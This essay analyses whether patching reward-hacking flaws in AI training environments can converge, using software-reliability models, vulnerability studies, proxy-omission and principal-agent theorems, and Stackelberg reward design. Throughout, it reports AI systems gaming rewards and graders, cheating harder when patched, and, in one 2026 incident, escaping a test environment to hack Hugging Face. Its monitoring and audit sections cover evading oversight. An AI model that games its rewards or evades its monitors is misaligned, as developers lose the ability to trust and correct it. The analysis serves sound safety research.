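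A related theoretical result concerns finite sets of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, only trivial pairs are unhackable, such as pairs in which one reward never varies. For any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair exists. But this doesn't show that a designer's patches will lead to a proxy that is unhackable with respect to what that designer wants.

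### The time it takes to find the last flaw

Software engineers use statistical models to estimate how many faults remain in a program from the pace at which testers find them. The Jelinski–Moranda model, one of the oldest, matches the finite argument closely. A program starts with N flaws. Testers find each remaining flaw at the same rate r and remove it at once without adding another. When k flaws remain, discoveries come at a rate of rk, so the average wait for the next one is 1/(rk). Adding up the waits gives the average time to clear all N flaws:

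(1/r)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N).

Suppose an environment has 20 flaws and r is 0.01 per run of the search. The first flaw takes 5 runs to find, the last takes another 100, and finding all 20 takes about 360. The first ten flaws take 67 of those runs, while the last five take 228.

The total number of runs grows slowly with the number of flaws. If each run searches a whole collection of environments, clearing 2,000 flaws takes about 820 runs, little more than twice as many as clearing 20, although the engineers still have to write 2,000 patches.

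A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no flaws remain. If one flaw remains and each run has a 1% chance of finding it, 100 runs will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 runs will still miss it about 5% of the time.

In the Musa–Okumoto model, each discovery lowers the discovery rate by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount, so discoveries slow down but never stop. If λ is the starting rate and θ sets how fast it falls, the expected number of discoveries after t runs is (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt). The table compares the two models, both starting at 0.20 discoveries per run. In the Musa–Okumoto column, θ is 0.1, so each discovery lowers the rate by about 10%.

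| Runs | Expected discoveries, Jelinski–Moranda | Expected discoveries, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| 360 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| 3,600 | 20.0 | 42.9 |

During the first 360 runs, an engineer would struggle to tell which model was right from the number of flaws found alone. By 3,600 runs, one search would have ended long ago, while the other would have found more than 20 further flaws.

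A finite stock of flaws produces a curve similar to the Musa–Okumoto model's if some flaws are much harder to find than others, so a good fit to that model does not prove that the flaws are infinite. If ten of the 20 flaws are each found at a rate of 0.01 per run and the other ten at 0.0001, clearing the easy ten takes about 290 runs on average, and clearing the hard ten about 29,000. A team that stops after a few thousand runs will have seen discoveries slow but not stop, even though the stock is finite.

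The rates also depend on the policy, since a stronger one can have a higher r for the same flaw. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when easier routes are blocked. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether more capable models also hack more often.

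Records of past exploits offer another estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a type not seen before by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of items. If engineers have recorded 50 exploits and six of them are the only examples of their type, the next exploit has about a 6/50, or 12%, chance of being a new type. This works because if one of the 50 is set aside at random, there is a 6 in 50 chance that the remaining 49 include nothing of its type, and the 51st exploit is in nearly the same position.

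The Good–Turing estimate measures how often unseen types should turn up, not how many there are. The 12% could come from one type or from a thousand rare ones. The estimate also assumes that new exploits come from the same distribution as the old ones, and a patch changes that distribution. Suppose the policy used exploits in 30% of its attempts and engineers then closed every recorded type. Any further exploit would be of a new type, but if the policy otherwise behaved as before, exploits should appear in only about 3.6% of attempts (12% of 30%). Continued training would then reinforce the exploits that earn reward, and the rate could climb again.

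### Whether fixing security holes has used them up

Security researchers have collected decades of data on a similar question. If software has a limited number of vulnerabilities and people keep fixing them, reports of new ones in the same code should become rarer.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) looked for this decline in a US government vulnerability database. He used the Goel–Okumoto model, which, like Jelinski–Moranda, assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of flaws that remain. He found no statistically significant downward trend for four widely used operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 usable records gave a half-life of about two and a half years, but that method exaggerates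 depletion because recent programs cannot yet have old vulnerabilities. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

His database often failed to record the oldest affected version of a program, so the vulnerabilities' ages were unreliable. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) avoided the problem by tracing each vulnerability through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But it took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported.

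Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only Musa–Okumoto fitted acceptably. Its estimate of the reporting rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, which implies that the rate halves roughly every 80 discoveries. The software they used also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. That percentage is best read as a rough index, because the model sets no limit on the total number of discoveries.

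Estimates of vulnerability depletion became less optimistic as the data improved. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found depletion in OpenBSD, but Ozment later added a note that the depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly than he had first calculated.

Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports may mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are searching. The two could be confused in practice. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Designers of training environments have an advantage because they can count the attempts in each search and compare discoveries per thousand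 attempts.

A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the depletion argument for old code. It followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. In both, the density of vulnerabilities generally declined, although the latest releases may look safer than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. New code showed no steady improvement. In one OpenBSD release, the overall density rose, partly because its new code introduced nine vulnerabilities.

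In 2026 AI made the search much faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes two searches for vulnerabilities in Firefox with Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release, and an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in a later one. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. Its main reason is that Firefox was designed in modules that people can understand, and the AI has so far found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Easier discovery should also help defenders more than attackers, who used to benefit from spending months on a single bug.

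The two numbers alone do not show depletion. They rose more than tenfold with a better searcher, so they reflect the search rate r more than the number of flaws N. If the stock of flaws is finite, a higher r exhausts it much sooner. In the example with 20 flaws, a search ten times as fast would finish in 36 runs instead of 360. If the stock is being depleted, later searches of the same code by models at least as strong should find fewer bugs. Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, it may become too complex for people to understand and its bugs may multiply as fast as AI can find them.

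Training also differs from browser security in its timing. Mozilla's engineers can fix a bug before any attacker uses it. In training, the algorithm rewards a policy for discovering a flaw, and the engineers may patch the flaw only after the habit has formed. If a different model searches for flaws before training, the engineers are closer to Mozilla's position.

### Patches that add flaws and tasks that bring new ones

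The third step requires patches that add no flaws. If each patch instead adds a new flaw with probability p, it reduces the number of remaining flaws by 1 − p on average, so the expected number of patches is N/(1 − p). With 20 flaws and p = 0.3, the designer needs about 29 patches on average, and the search takes about 514 runs instead of 360. With p = 0.9, patching still ends, but it takes 200 patches on average. If each patch adds one or more new flaws on average, the expected number of patches is infinite.

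The value of p depends on the patch. Moving an answer file out of the agent's reach adds almost nothing that could go wrong, while a new detector has gaps of its own. A patch can also do harm without opening an exploit. In the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues checked patches against a single reference solution, and the patching model blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that this solution never used. Honest agents that compile code that way would lose reward. The loop runs an honest solver to catch this damage, but it can catch only damage that affects the solutions the solver tries.

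Even with perfect patches, there may be too many flaws to fix. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) argues that as tasks become longer and more complex, the number of possible actions grows too fast for people to patch every exploit by hand. Meanwhile, the optimizer's power would grow exponentially. He accepts that patching probably works very well in the short term. To keep up after that, he proposes using AI for defense too, as the automatic loops do.

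Developers also keep adding environments, which bring new exploits. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a growing market in new tasks, especially office work and longer assignments. Many of these tasks run on imitations of commercial websites, which one researcher at an AI lab described as often buggy and useless. The founder of a company that builds environments said it takes "many many iterations" to check one against reward hacking. Developers may also replace a task with a harder one once the policy solves it about 70% of the time. They can therefore drop an environment before anyone has found all its flaws, and the new one will have flaws of its own.

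Suppose new environments add flaws at a rate of a per run, and the search finds each open flaw at rate r. The number of open flaws settles at a/r, where new flaws arrive as fast as existing ones are found. With r = 0.01 and one new flaw every ten runs, about ten flaws stay open however long the patching continues. A search ten times as fast would reduce that to one. Under these conditions the designer can limit the number of open flaws but cannot bring it to zero.

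Developers may not have to eliminate every exploit. One commenter on *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argued that they need only make cheating not worth the risk, as the police do with crime, and suggested investigations and sting operations in environments that models had exploited before. Suppose an exploit gets a reward of 0.95 if nobody notices and nothing if the monitor catches it, while honest work gets 0.60. Cheating then has a lower expected reward than honest work if the monitor catches more than about 37% of attempts, because 0.63 × 0.95 is roughly 0.60. Deterrence works only if the policy cannot tell which environments have weak monitoring.

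Another commenter objected that cheating is not a natural category, because the behaviors that earn reward form a continuous range and a smart model generalizes from one part of it to another. If so, the designer must decide where cheating begins before counting flaws. That is easy when a model steals an answer file, but much harder when the reward depends on someone's opinion of an answer.

### Human raters and AI judges

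The argument that exploits are finite is strongest when the reward comes from a fixed program. Engineers can read a test suite line by line, and fixing one test usually doesn't change the scores from the others. A fix such as moving a timer out of the agent's reach also stays in place.

A human rater has no source code that the designer can inspect for flaws. The designer can tell raters to ignore a confident tone, but this doesn't reveal what else sways them, and they may not follow the instruction consistently. Raters also tire, change their standards and leave, which can bring back old flaws in the reward or add new ones even if the instructions stay the same.

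An AI judge has a fixed set of weights, so it satisfies the first step of the argument. Its flaws are also finite in a narrow sense, since there are only so many possible answers of a given length. But for answers of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, that number is 10 to the power of 5,000, which is too large to limit patching in practice. The third step is weaker, because when designers retrain a judge to recognize one exploit, they change weights that also affect its scores for unrelated answers. In the experiment described earlier, researchers retrained a reward model on known exploits, and the policy then found mostly different ones.

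In a 2024 post that Willison (2024) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that developers could not run reinforcement learning from human feedback for long, because the model soon learned to game the reward model. Stopping early limits the damage but does not fix the reward model's flaws.

Beren attributes the difficulty to a shortage of information. The policy can submit any number of answers and receive a score for each, but the reward model learns what people want from a limited number of examples, and people have to label at least the difficult ones. If the policy produces an ambiguous answer, there may be no one who can say whether it is an exploit. Patching a judge may therefore require people to form a new opinion about what is acceptable, unlike patching a test suite, where the designer already knows which rule is wrong.

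He is also hopeful because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A judge that starts with a good general sense of what is reasonable might recognize exploits that no one has labeled. He expects this to work for a while and then fail as the policy grows stronger.

Many current failures do not involve hard judgments. Beren discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while attempting a task that was impossible as set. Almost any AI judge, if asked, would have called this wrong, but the grader checked only whether the models had the right answer. Designers can fix such failures with information they already have, and Beren thinks current systems are still very far from being limited by missing information.

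## Models of rewards that omit part of what the designer wants

The grader in the Hugging Face incident scored the answer and ignored how the models had reached it. Several mathematical models treat flaws in a reward as omissions like this one, and a patch as adding what was missing. They can be used to calculate how much value each patch recovers, which can't be determined by counting the remaining flaws.

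### Four attributes and a limited budget

The best-known of these models is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). It describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, and the designer wants more of each. The designer gives an agent a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum. The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

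In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Because of the squares, each further gain in an attribute uses more of that 100. Raising one from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

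Suppose that every attribute has a minimum of zero and that the proxy is the sum of the attributes the designer includes. If the designer includes only advertising revenue, the agent spends the whole budget on it. Revenue reaches 10, the other attributes fall to zero, and the true value is 10. If the designer then patches the proxy by adding engagement quality, the agent splits the budget and each of the two attributes reaches √50, or about 7.07. If the designer includes J attributes, the true value is 10√J.

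| Attributes named | Level of each named attribute | Level of each unnamed attribute | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.00 | none left | 20.0 |

These patches converge. Each one raises the true value, and after the last one the proxy includes all four attributes. Someone who monitored only community well-being would see no progress until the designer added it to the proxy, because the agent keeps every omitted attribute at zero.

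A series of patches that converges can still do harm before it is finished. If all four attributes start at 4.5, the true value is 18 before the agent does anything. Optimizing a proxy that includes only one, two or three of the attributes leaves the true value below 18, so the designer would do better not to run the agent until the proxy includes all four.

Now suppose that the designer can never include more than two attributes in the proxy at once, perhaps because the designer lacks the resources to measure more. The designer sees that well-being has collapsed and replaces engagement quality with it in the proxy. Well-being recovers to 7.07, engagement quality falls to zero, and the true value is still 14.1. Any other swap has the same result if the agent has time to finish optimizing. This is displacement, in which every patch fixes the problem it addresses but the loss moves to another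 attribute. The only difference from the case in the table is that new patches replace old ones instead of adding to them.

### How far the neglected attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles at some final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the agent could not have settled yet. The argument doesn't require the agent to know that the unnamed attribute exists or want to damage it.

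The damage depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives an example with two attributes. The true value is x + y, and the agent can reach any state where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best such state has both attributes at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy includes only x and the minimum of y is zero, x and the total both end at 4.25. If the minimum is −10, x rises only to 4.32, while the total drops to about −5.7. If the minimum is −100, the total drops to about −95.7, because the agent gives up another 90 units of y for almost no gain in x.

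The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives two conditions under which every incomplete proxy leads to an arbitrarily large loss. First, at least one unnamed attribute must have a low enough minimum. Second, trade-offs between any attributes must eventually become harmful. That is, for any level of value, states far enough away in any direction must be either unreachable or below that level. (Mathematically, the set of reachable states above any given level of value, leaving the minimums aside, is compact.) Where trade-offs never become harmful, some incomplete proxies are harmless. In another of Neth's cases, the true value is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy names only y. Moving a unit from x to y always raises the true value, so the designer loses nothing by leaving x out.

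Neth has two objections to the theorem as an account of why proxies fail. First, it does not cover worlds where the minimums are not low. In his two-attribute case, an agent that starts at 2 and 2 and maximizes x alone ends with a utility of 4.25, slightly better than the 4 it started with. Second, the compactness condition excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

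He suggests a different condition, which is that the starting state is balanced. This means that driving one particular attribute that the proxy omits to its minimum would lose more value than any gains in the other attributes could make up. Fully optimizing the proxy must then end in a state worth less than the starting one. The state with all four attributes at 4.5 meets this condition, since any state with an attribute at zero is worth at most 17.3.

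This weaker claim is usually the relevant one for patching. Neglecting most of the attributes that a training reward omits can do only limited harm. A coding agent that ignores readability produces code nobody can maintain, but the harm goes no further. An agent that ignores the security of other people's servers can do much more harm, so that omission deserves an earlier patch even if it has less effect on everyday work.

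### Complete proxies with the wrong weights

A proxy can include every attribute the designer values and still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that count all of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than the designer would. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its proxy counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The AI might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

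They prove that, when the reachable states are bounded, such a proxy can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the four-attribute example, one of those states has advertising revenue at 10 and the other three attributes at zero. A badly weighted proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore do as much damage as one that includes only revenue.

Milder errors also reduce the true value. Suppose the proxy already contains three attributes with weight 1, and the designer adds the fourth with weight w. The agent then reaches a true value of 10(3 + w)/√(3 + w²). This is 20 at a weight of 1, 18.9 at 2, 17.3 at 3 (the same as without the patch), and 16.1 at 4. A designer alarmed by a collapse in well-being might well give it a weight of 4, which would leave the true value lower than before the patch.

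Cross and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that harmful proxies exist and does not estimate how often training would produce one. An overweighted attribute is also easier to correct than a missing one if the designer is monitoring the other attributes, because correcting it requires no new measurement.

### Updating the proxy while the agent works

In the cases so far, the agent finishes optimizing each proxy before the next patch arrives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze a version in which a human observes the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. The human responds to what has already happened, unlike the designer in game-theoretic models, who anticipates how the policy will react.

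Without further assumptions, the human can't guarantee any benefit. An agent might raise an attribute the proxy includes by a tiny amount ε while cutting one it omits by 1/ε. Running such an agent for any length of time can do more harm than good, so the strategy with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero.

The result changes if the agent lowers unnamed attributes only as far as it must to raise the named ones. The human can then choose which attributes to name by their *sensitivity*, the true value gained per extra unit of resource. In the four-attribute example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the lowest attributes are the most sensitive. If the proxy names the J most sensitive attributes, the agent moves resources from the other attributes to these, where they add more true value. Near the current state, any increase in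 the proxy then also increases the true value.

For example, let revenue and engagement quality start at 7 while diversity and well-being start at 1. The squares add up to 100 and the true value is 16. The human can name two attributes and chooses diversity and well-being. Raising diversity from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of the budget. If the agent takes them all from revenue, revenue falls only to 6.78. If the agent instead raises both named attributes by drawing evenly on revenue and engagement quality until all four equal 5, the true value reaches 20.

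Without an update at that point, the agent drives revenue and engagement quality down to zero, and the true value falls to 14.1. Optimizing the same proxy therefore first raises the true value by 4 and then lowers it by almost 6. Improvement is guaranteed only if each update comes before the agent has moved so far that the named attributes are no longer the most sensitive ones.

The guarantee can also stop holding before the agent reaches the optimum. Suppose the agent draws only on revenue and leaves engagement quality at 7. Revenue, diversity and well-being then all equal 4.12, and the true value is 19.4. These three attributes are equally sensitive, but the human can name only two of them. An agent told to raise those two should do so by lowering engagement quality, but it could lower the third attribute instead, which would make things worse.

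To guarantee reaching the optimum, the human also needs the agent to hold fixed every attribute the proxy omits. Each update puts the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one in the proxy, and the agent trades only between them. Repeated swapping got stuck with revenue and engagement quality at 7.07 and the others at zero. From that state, if the proxy includes revenue and diversity, those two settle at 5 each and the value rises from 14.1 to 17.1. A proxy with engagement quality and well-being then brings it to 20. The proxy still includes only two attributes at a time, but the loss no longer moves from one attribute to another because the agent can't take resources from those outside the proxy.

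That requirement is hard to meet in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Neth adds that the human would have to be able to measure every attribute at some point and know its sensitivity in each state. Someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth instead suggests running the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then building a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but delayed effects or unrelated events can mislead the human, and improvement is not guaranteed.

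Slow movement is the easier assumption to satisfy in training, because a developer can audit the policy more often or train it less between audits. It fits gradual neglect, such as answers that get a little longer and vaguer with each round, much better than it fits an agent that overwrites the grader's timer. Overwriting the timer takes the score from ordinary to maximal in a single attempt, so there may be no intermediate stage at which an audit could have caught the decline.

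### Effort that goes where the measurements are

Economists studied the same problem in human workers decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Some teachers cheated, which is closer to a reward exploit. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her class the answers to a statewide test.

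In their model, a worker divides a single stock of attention among tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. They apply it to a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all his attention into finishing on time. With a fixed wage, he is still willing to do some work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore has no bonus for punctuality, even though the homeowner can measure it.

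This suggests a patch that the four-attribute example leaves out. When the designer cannot measure a neglected attribute, weakening the reward for the attributes that compete with it may help. This works only if the worker does some good work without being paid for it. It is unnecessary when the tasks support each other. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding basic skills teaching improves both.

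*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this model to AI. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of output quality, of which the reward source measures K. The reward drives a share λ of the agent's behavior, between 0 and 1, and the designer's priorities, which the agent has absorbed in training, drive the rest. When allocating effort, the agent weights a measured dimension by λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance and r is its weight in the reward, and an unmeasured dimension by only (1 − λ)w.

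They prove that, whenever K is smaller than N, unmeasured dimensions never get more than their ideal effort and the total value is below the best possible. For example, if two dimensions each have a weight of 1, only one is measured, and λ is 0.9, the pull is 1 on the measured dimension and 0.1 on the other. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the pulls, so the measured dimension gets 99% of the effort and the output is worth 77% of the ideal.

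Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug. For a series of patches, the theorem shows only that some loss remains as long as anything is unmeasured. That is also true in the four-attribute example, where the patches converged and each reduced the loss. The theorem also leaves open what happens when the same work improves several dimensions. Wang and Huang note that careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so effort aimed at a measured dimension may also improve an unmeasured one.

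### Whether tools add dimensions faster than designers can check them

A second theorem by Wang and Huang makes the stronger case against convergence, because it concerns a target that keeps moving. They assume that every tool an agent can use adds a dimension of quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one properly to the other. If a fixed share a of all pairs interact in this way, an agent with T tools has at least

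T + aT(T − 1)/2

dimensions. The second term grows with the square of the number of tools. If the budget for checking grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions covered falls toward zero as tools accumulate. The table assumes that a is 0.2, that the agent has exactly the minimum number of dimensions, and that the designer writes two checks per tool, each covering a different dimension.

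| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 295 | 100 | 34% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 200 | 18% |
| 200 | 4,180 | 400 | 10% |

The claims that coverage tends to zero and that hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools depend entirely on this growth, but the result that unmeasured dimensions lose effort does not. If an agent has a fixed set of 100 tools, the designer can finish patching by adding 890 checks, so patching fails to catch up only if developers keep adding tools.

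Wang and Huang also use their first theorem to argue that harm grows as coverage falls, but the theorem shows only that a loss exists. In their model, the loss need not grow as coverage falls. The next table extends the square-root example to many equally important dimensions, with λ still at 0.9. In the middle column, each measured dimension has the same reward weight however many are measured. In the right-hand column, the total reward is constant, so the weight on each measured dimension rises as the share of dimensions measured shrinks.

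| Coverage | Value achieved, fixed reward per dimension | Value achieved, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 69% of the best possible | 62% |
| 18% | 61% | 47% |
| 9% | 57% | 33% |
| 1% | 77% | 11% |

With a fixed reward per dimension, the loss eventually shrinks as the designer measures less, because most of the agent's effort then follows the priorities it has absorbed, as with the contractor on a fixed wage. The right-hand column is probably closer to ordinary training, in which the algorithm reinforces the best-scoring attempts however little the score measures. In that case less coverage still means more harm, but this conclusion requires an assumption about the strength of the reward that is not in the theorem.

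Whether the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools depends on a. Wang and Huang defend a constant a by arguing that tools are worth combining only if some of them interact. This argument shows that a is above zero for a given set of tools, but not that it stays the same as the set grows. If each new tool interacts with about five others however large the set is, the number of interactions grows only in proportion to the number of tools.

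Two datasets built for training tool-using agents give very different values of a. *Firefly* (2026) has about 83,000 links, an average of 88 from each tool, where a language model judged that one tool's output could serve as another's input. That implies about 940 tools and a value of a between about 0.09 and 0.19, depending on how many links run in both directions. Two checks per tool would cover only 2–4% of the dimensions. *ParaAgent* (2026) maps a larger library of 50,011 tools, from sports data to finance, with 142,245 interacting pairs, so a is only about 0.0001. The formula then gives fewer than four dimensions per tool, so two checks per tool would cover about half of them and four would cover them all.

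The datasets define a link differently, and *ParaAgent* considered only pairs that had passed an initial filter, so some of the gap comes from how links were counted. Neither dataset records which links would need a separate check. Still, the contrast fits the view that quadratic growth is plausible within a group of related tools but implausible across a whole catalog, where many tools, such as a sports tool and a tax tool, are unrelated. An agent that works in one office on a few dozen closely connected programs is closer to the case of related tools.

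The theorem also assumes that the checking budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue that connecting a new tool takes about the same work each time, while checking it against all the existing ones takes more each time. Software testers can avoid part of this work because one test can exercise many pairs at once. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Going from 50 parameters to 100 quadruples the number of pairs but adds about 18% to the tests. NIST also reports that most software failures involve one or two factors, and that it has never seen one involving more than six.

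Those figures come from programs whose testers can tell when the output is wrong. For the model's purposes, a test that runs two tools together covers their interaction only if it also detects misuse and lowers the score. Building that check into the grader may take most of the effort.

Wang and Huang reject another shortcut, using a single judge to score the agent's entire performance. They argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K equals 1 however sophisticated the judge is. But they confuse the number of scores with the number of things a score depends on. In the four-attribute example, the complete proxy is a single number, the sum of the attributes, and maximizing it leads to the best possible state. A single judge's usefulness depends on whether its score responds to each dimension, and by how much.

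Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it. Coverage would then fall even with a fixed set of tools, and the designer's checks could lose their effect faster than new ones replaced them. They offer only a partial analysis to support this conjecture. Their argument about growth in the number of tools is easier to test. If it is right, the same base model should do worse on unmeasured dimensions when it has more tools. They propose this experiment but leave it to future work.

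## Games in which designer and policy keep adjusting to each other

The human in the model of omitted attributes reacts to the policy's response. A designer who instead plans for that response is playing a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it and makes its best reply.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this description to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The designer leads by choosing the reward model, and the algorithm follows by optimizing the policy against it. On this view, reward hacking is the follower's best reply to a badly chosen reward model, not a malfunction.

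### The best reward to commit to

To plan ahead, the designer needs to know how the policy will respond. Developers often train a language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the weight is 1/λ, the policy's best response to a reward r has an exact form:

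p(y) = p₀(y) e^(λr(y)) / Z.

Here p₀(y) is the probability of output y under the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wahi's idealized picture of training uses the same formula, with λ as the strength of optimization.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use this response to work out which reward the designer should commit to, and it usually differs from the designer's own valuation. In their example, a reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With λ = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer only to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%, for an average value of 1.69. The penalty keeps the policy close to its biased starting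 point, so the designer has to exaggerate the difference in value between the answers to overcome the bias.

They prove that if every reward must lie between 0 and some bound B, the best reward gives B to answers that the designer values above a threshold and 0 to answers below it. The right threshold equals the average value that the policy reaches after training on this reward, which is 1.69 in the example. The bound also limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model, and they use it to limit reward hacking. They tested a smoothed version on two models with about 8 billion parameters, steering the models' choice of words without retraining them. It gave the highest average reward in all four test settings, and GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of the unmodified methods in about two thirds of comparisons.

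The theorem takes the designer's valuation as correct. A variation on the example shows what can happen when it isn't. Suppose the reference model gives a poor answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. Their true values are 1, 2 and 0, but the designer's reward model values the exploit at 2.5. With λ = 1, the best threshold reward has these effects:

| Bound B | Threshold | Share of exploits | Average true value |
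|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.7% | 1.68 |
| 7 | 1.997 | 1.0% | 1.97 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 75% | 0.28 |

While the threshold stays below 2, the good answer and the exploit earn the same reward, so training raises both in proportion and the exploit remains rare. Once B passes about 7.5, the threshold rises above the good answer's value and only the exploit earns a reward. Giving the same reward to every answer above the threshold protects against a rare, overrated exploit, but a designer who keeps pursuing the highest measured value loses that protection.

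### Planning for the response and patching after it

A planned reward can also fail because the follower differs slightly from the designer's model of it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, list three such differences: the follower may choose differently between equally good options, perceive the reward differently, or fall short of its best response. Even a small difference can make the reward fail, because the best response can change abruptly when the reward changes only slightly.

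One of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows that commitment is valuable but fragile. The game is abstract, but its payoffs fit a designer choosing whether to audit and a policy choosing whether to exploit. Each cell lists the designer's payoff first.

| | Policy exploits | Policy works honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Audit | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

An audit lowers the designer's payoff by 1 whatever the policy does, so a designer who decides afresh each time never audits. The policy then exploits, and the designer gets 2. If the designer commits to auditing half the time, exploiting and honest work give the policy the same average payoff. The designer then averages 3.5 if the policy works honestly and 1.5 if it exploits. Committing to audit 51% of the time makes honest work the better choice for the policy, and the designer still averages 3.49.

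Wu and colleagues compute rewards that keep a margin of this kind. They prove that such rewards exist whenever the designer can get the best possible result without using up the whole reward budget. For patching, this means that a designer should aim to make the best exploit earn clearly less than honest work, not just the same.

A designer who patches only after seeing the policy's behavior does not anticipate how the policy will respond to the patch. Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows how much looking just one step ahead can matter. Two players control one number each, x and y, both starting at 0.5. The first player gains xy and the second loses it, and each repeatedly moves its number a small step in the direction that helps it. The point (x, y) spirals outward from the equilibrium at (0, 0), and after 50 steps its distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.707 to 0.907. If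 the first player allows for the second's next step when choosing its own, the distance falls to 0.502 instead.

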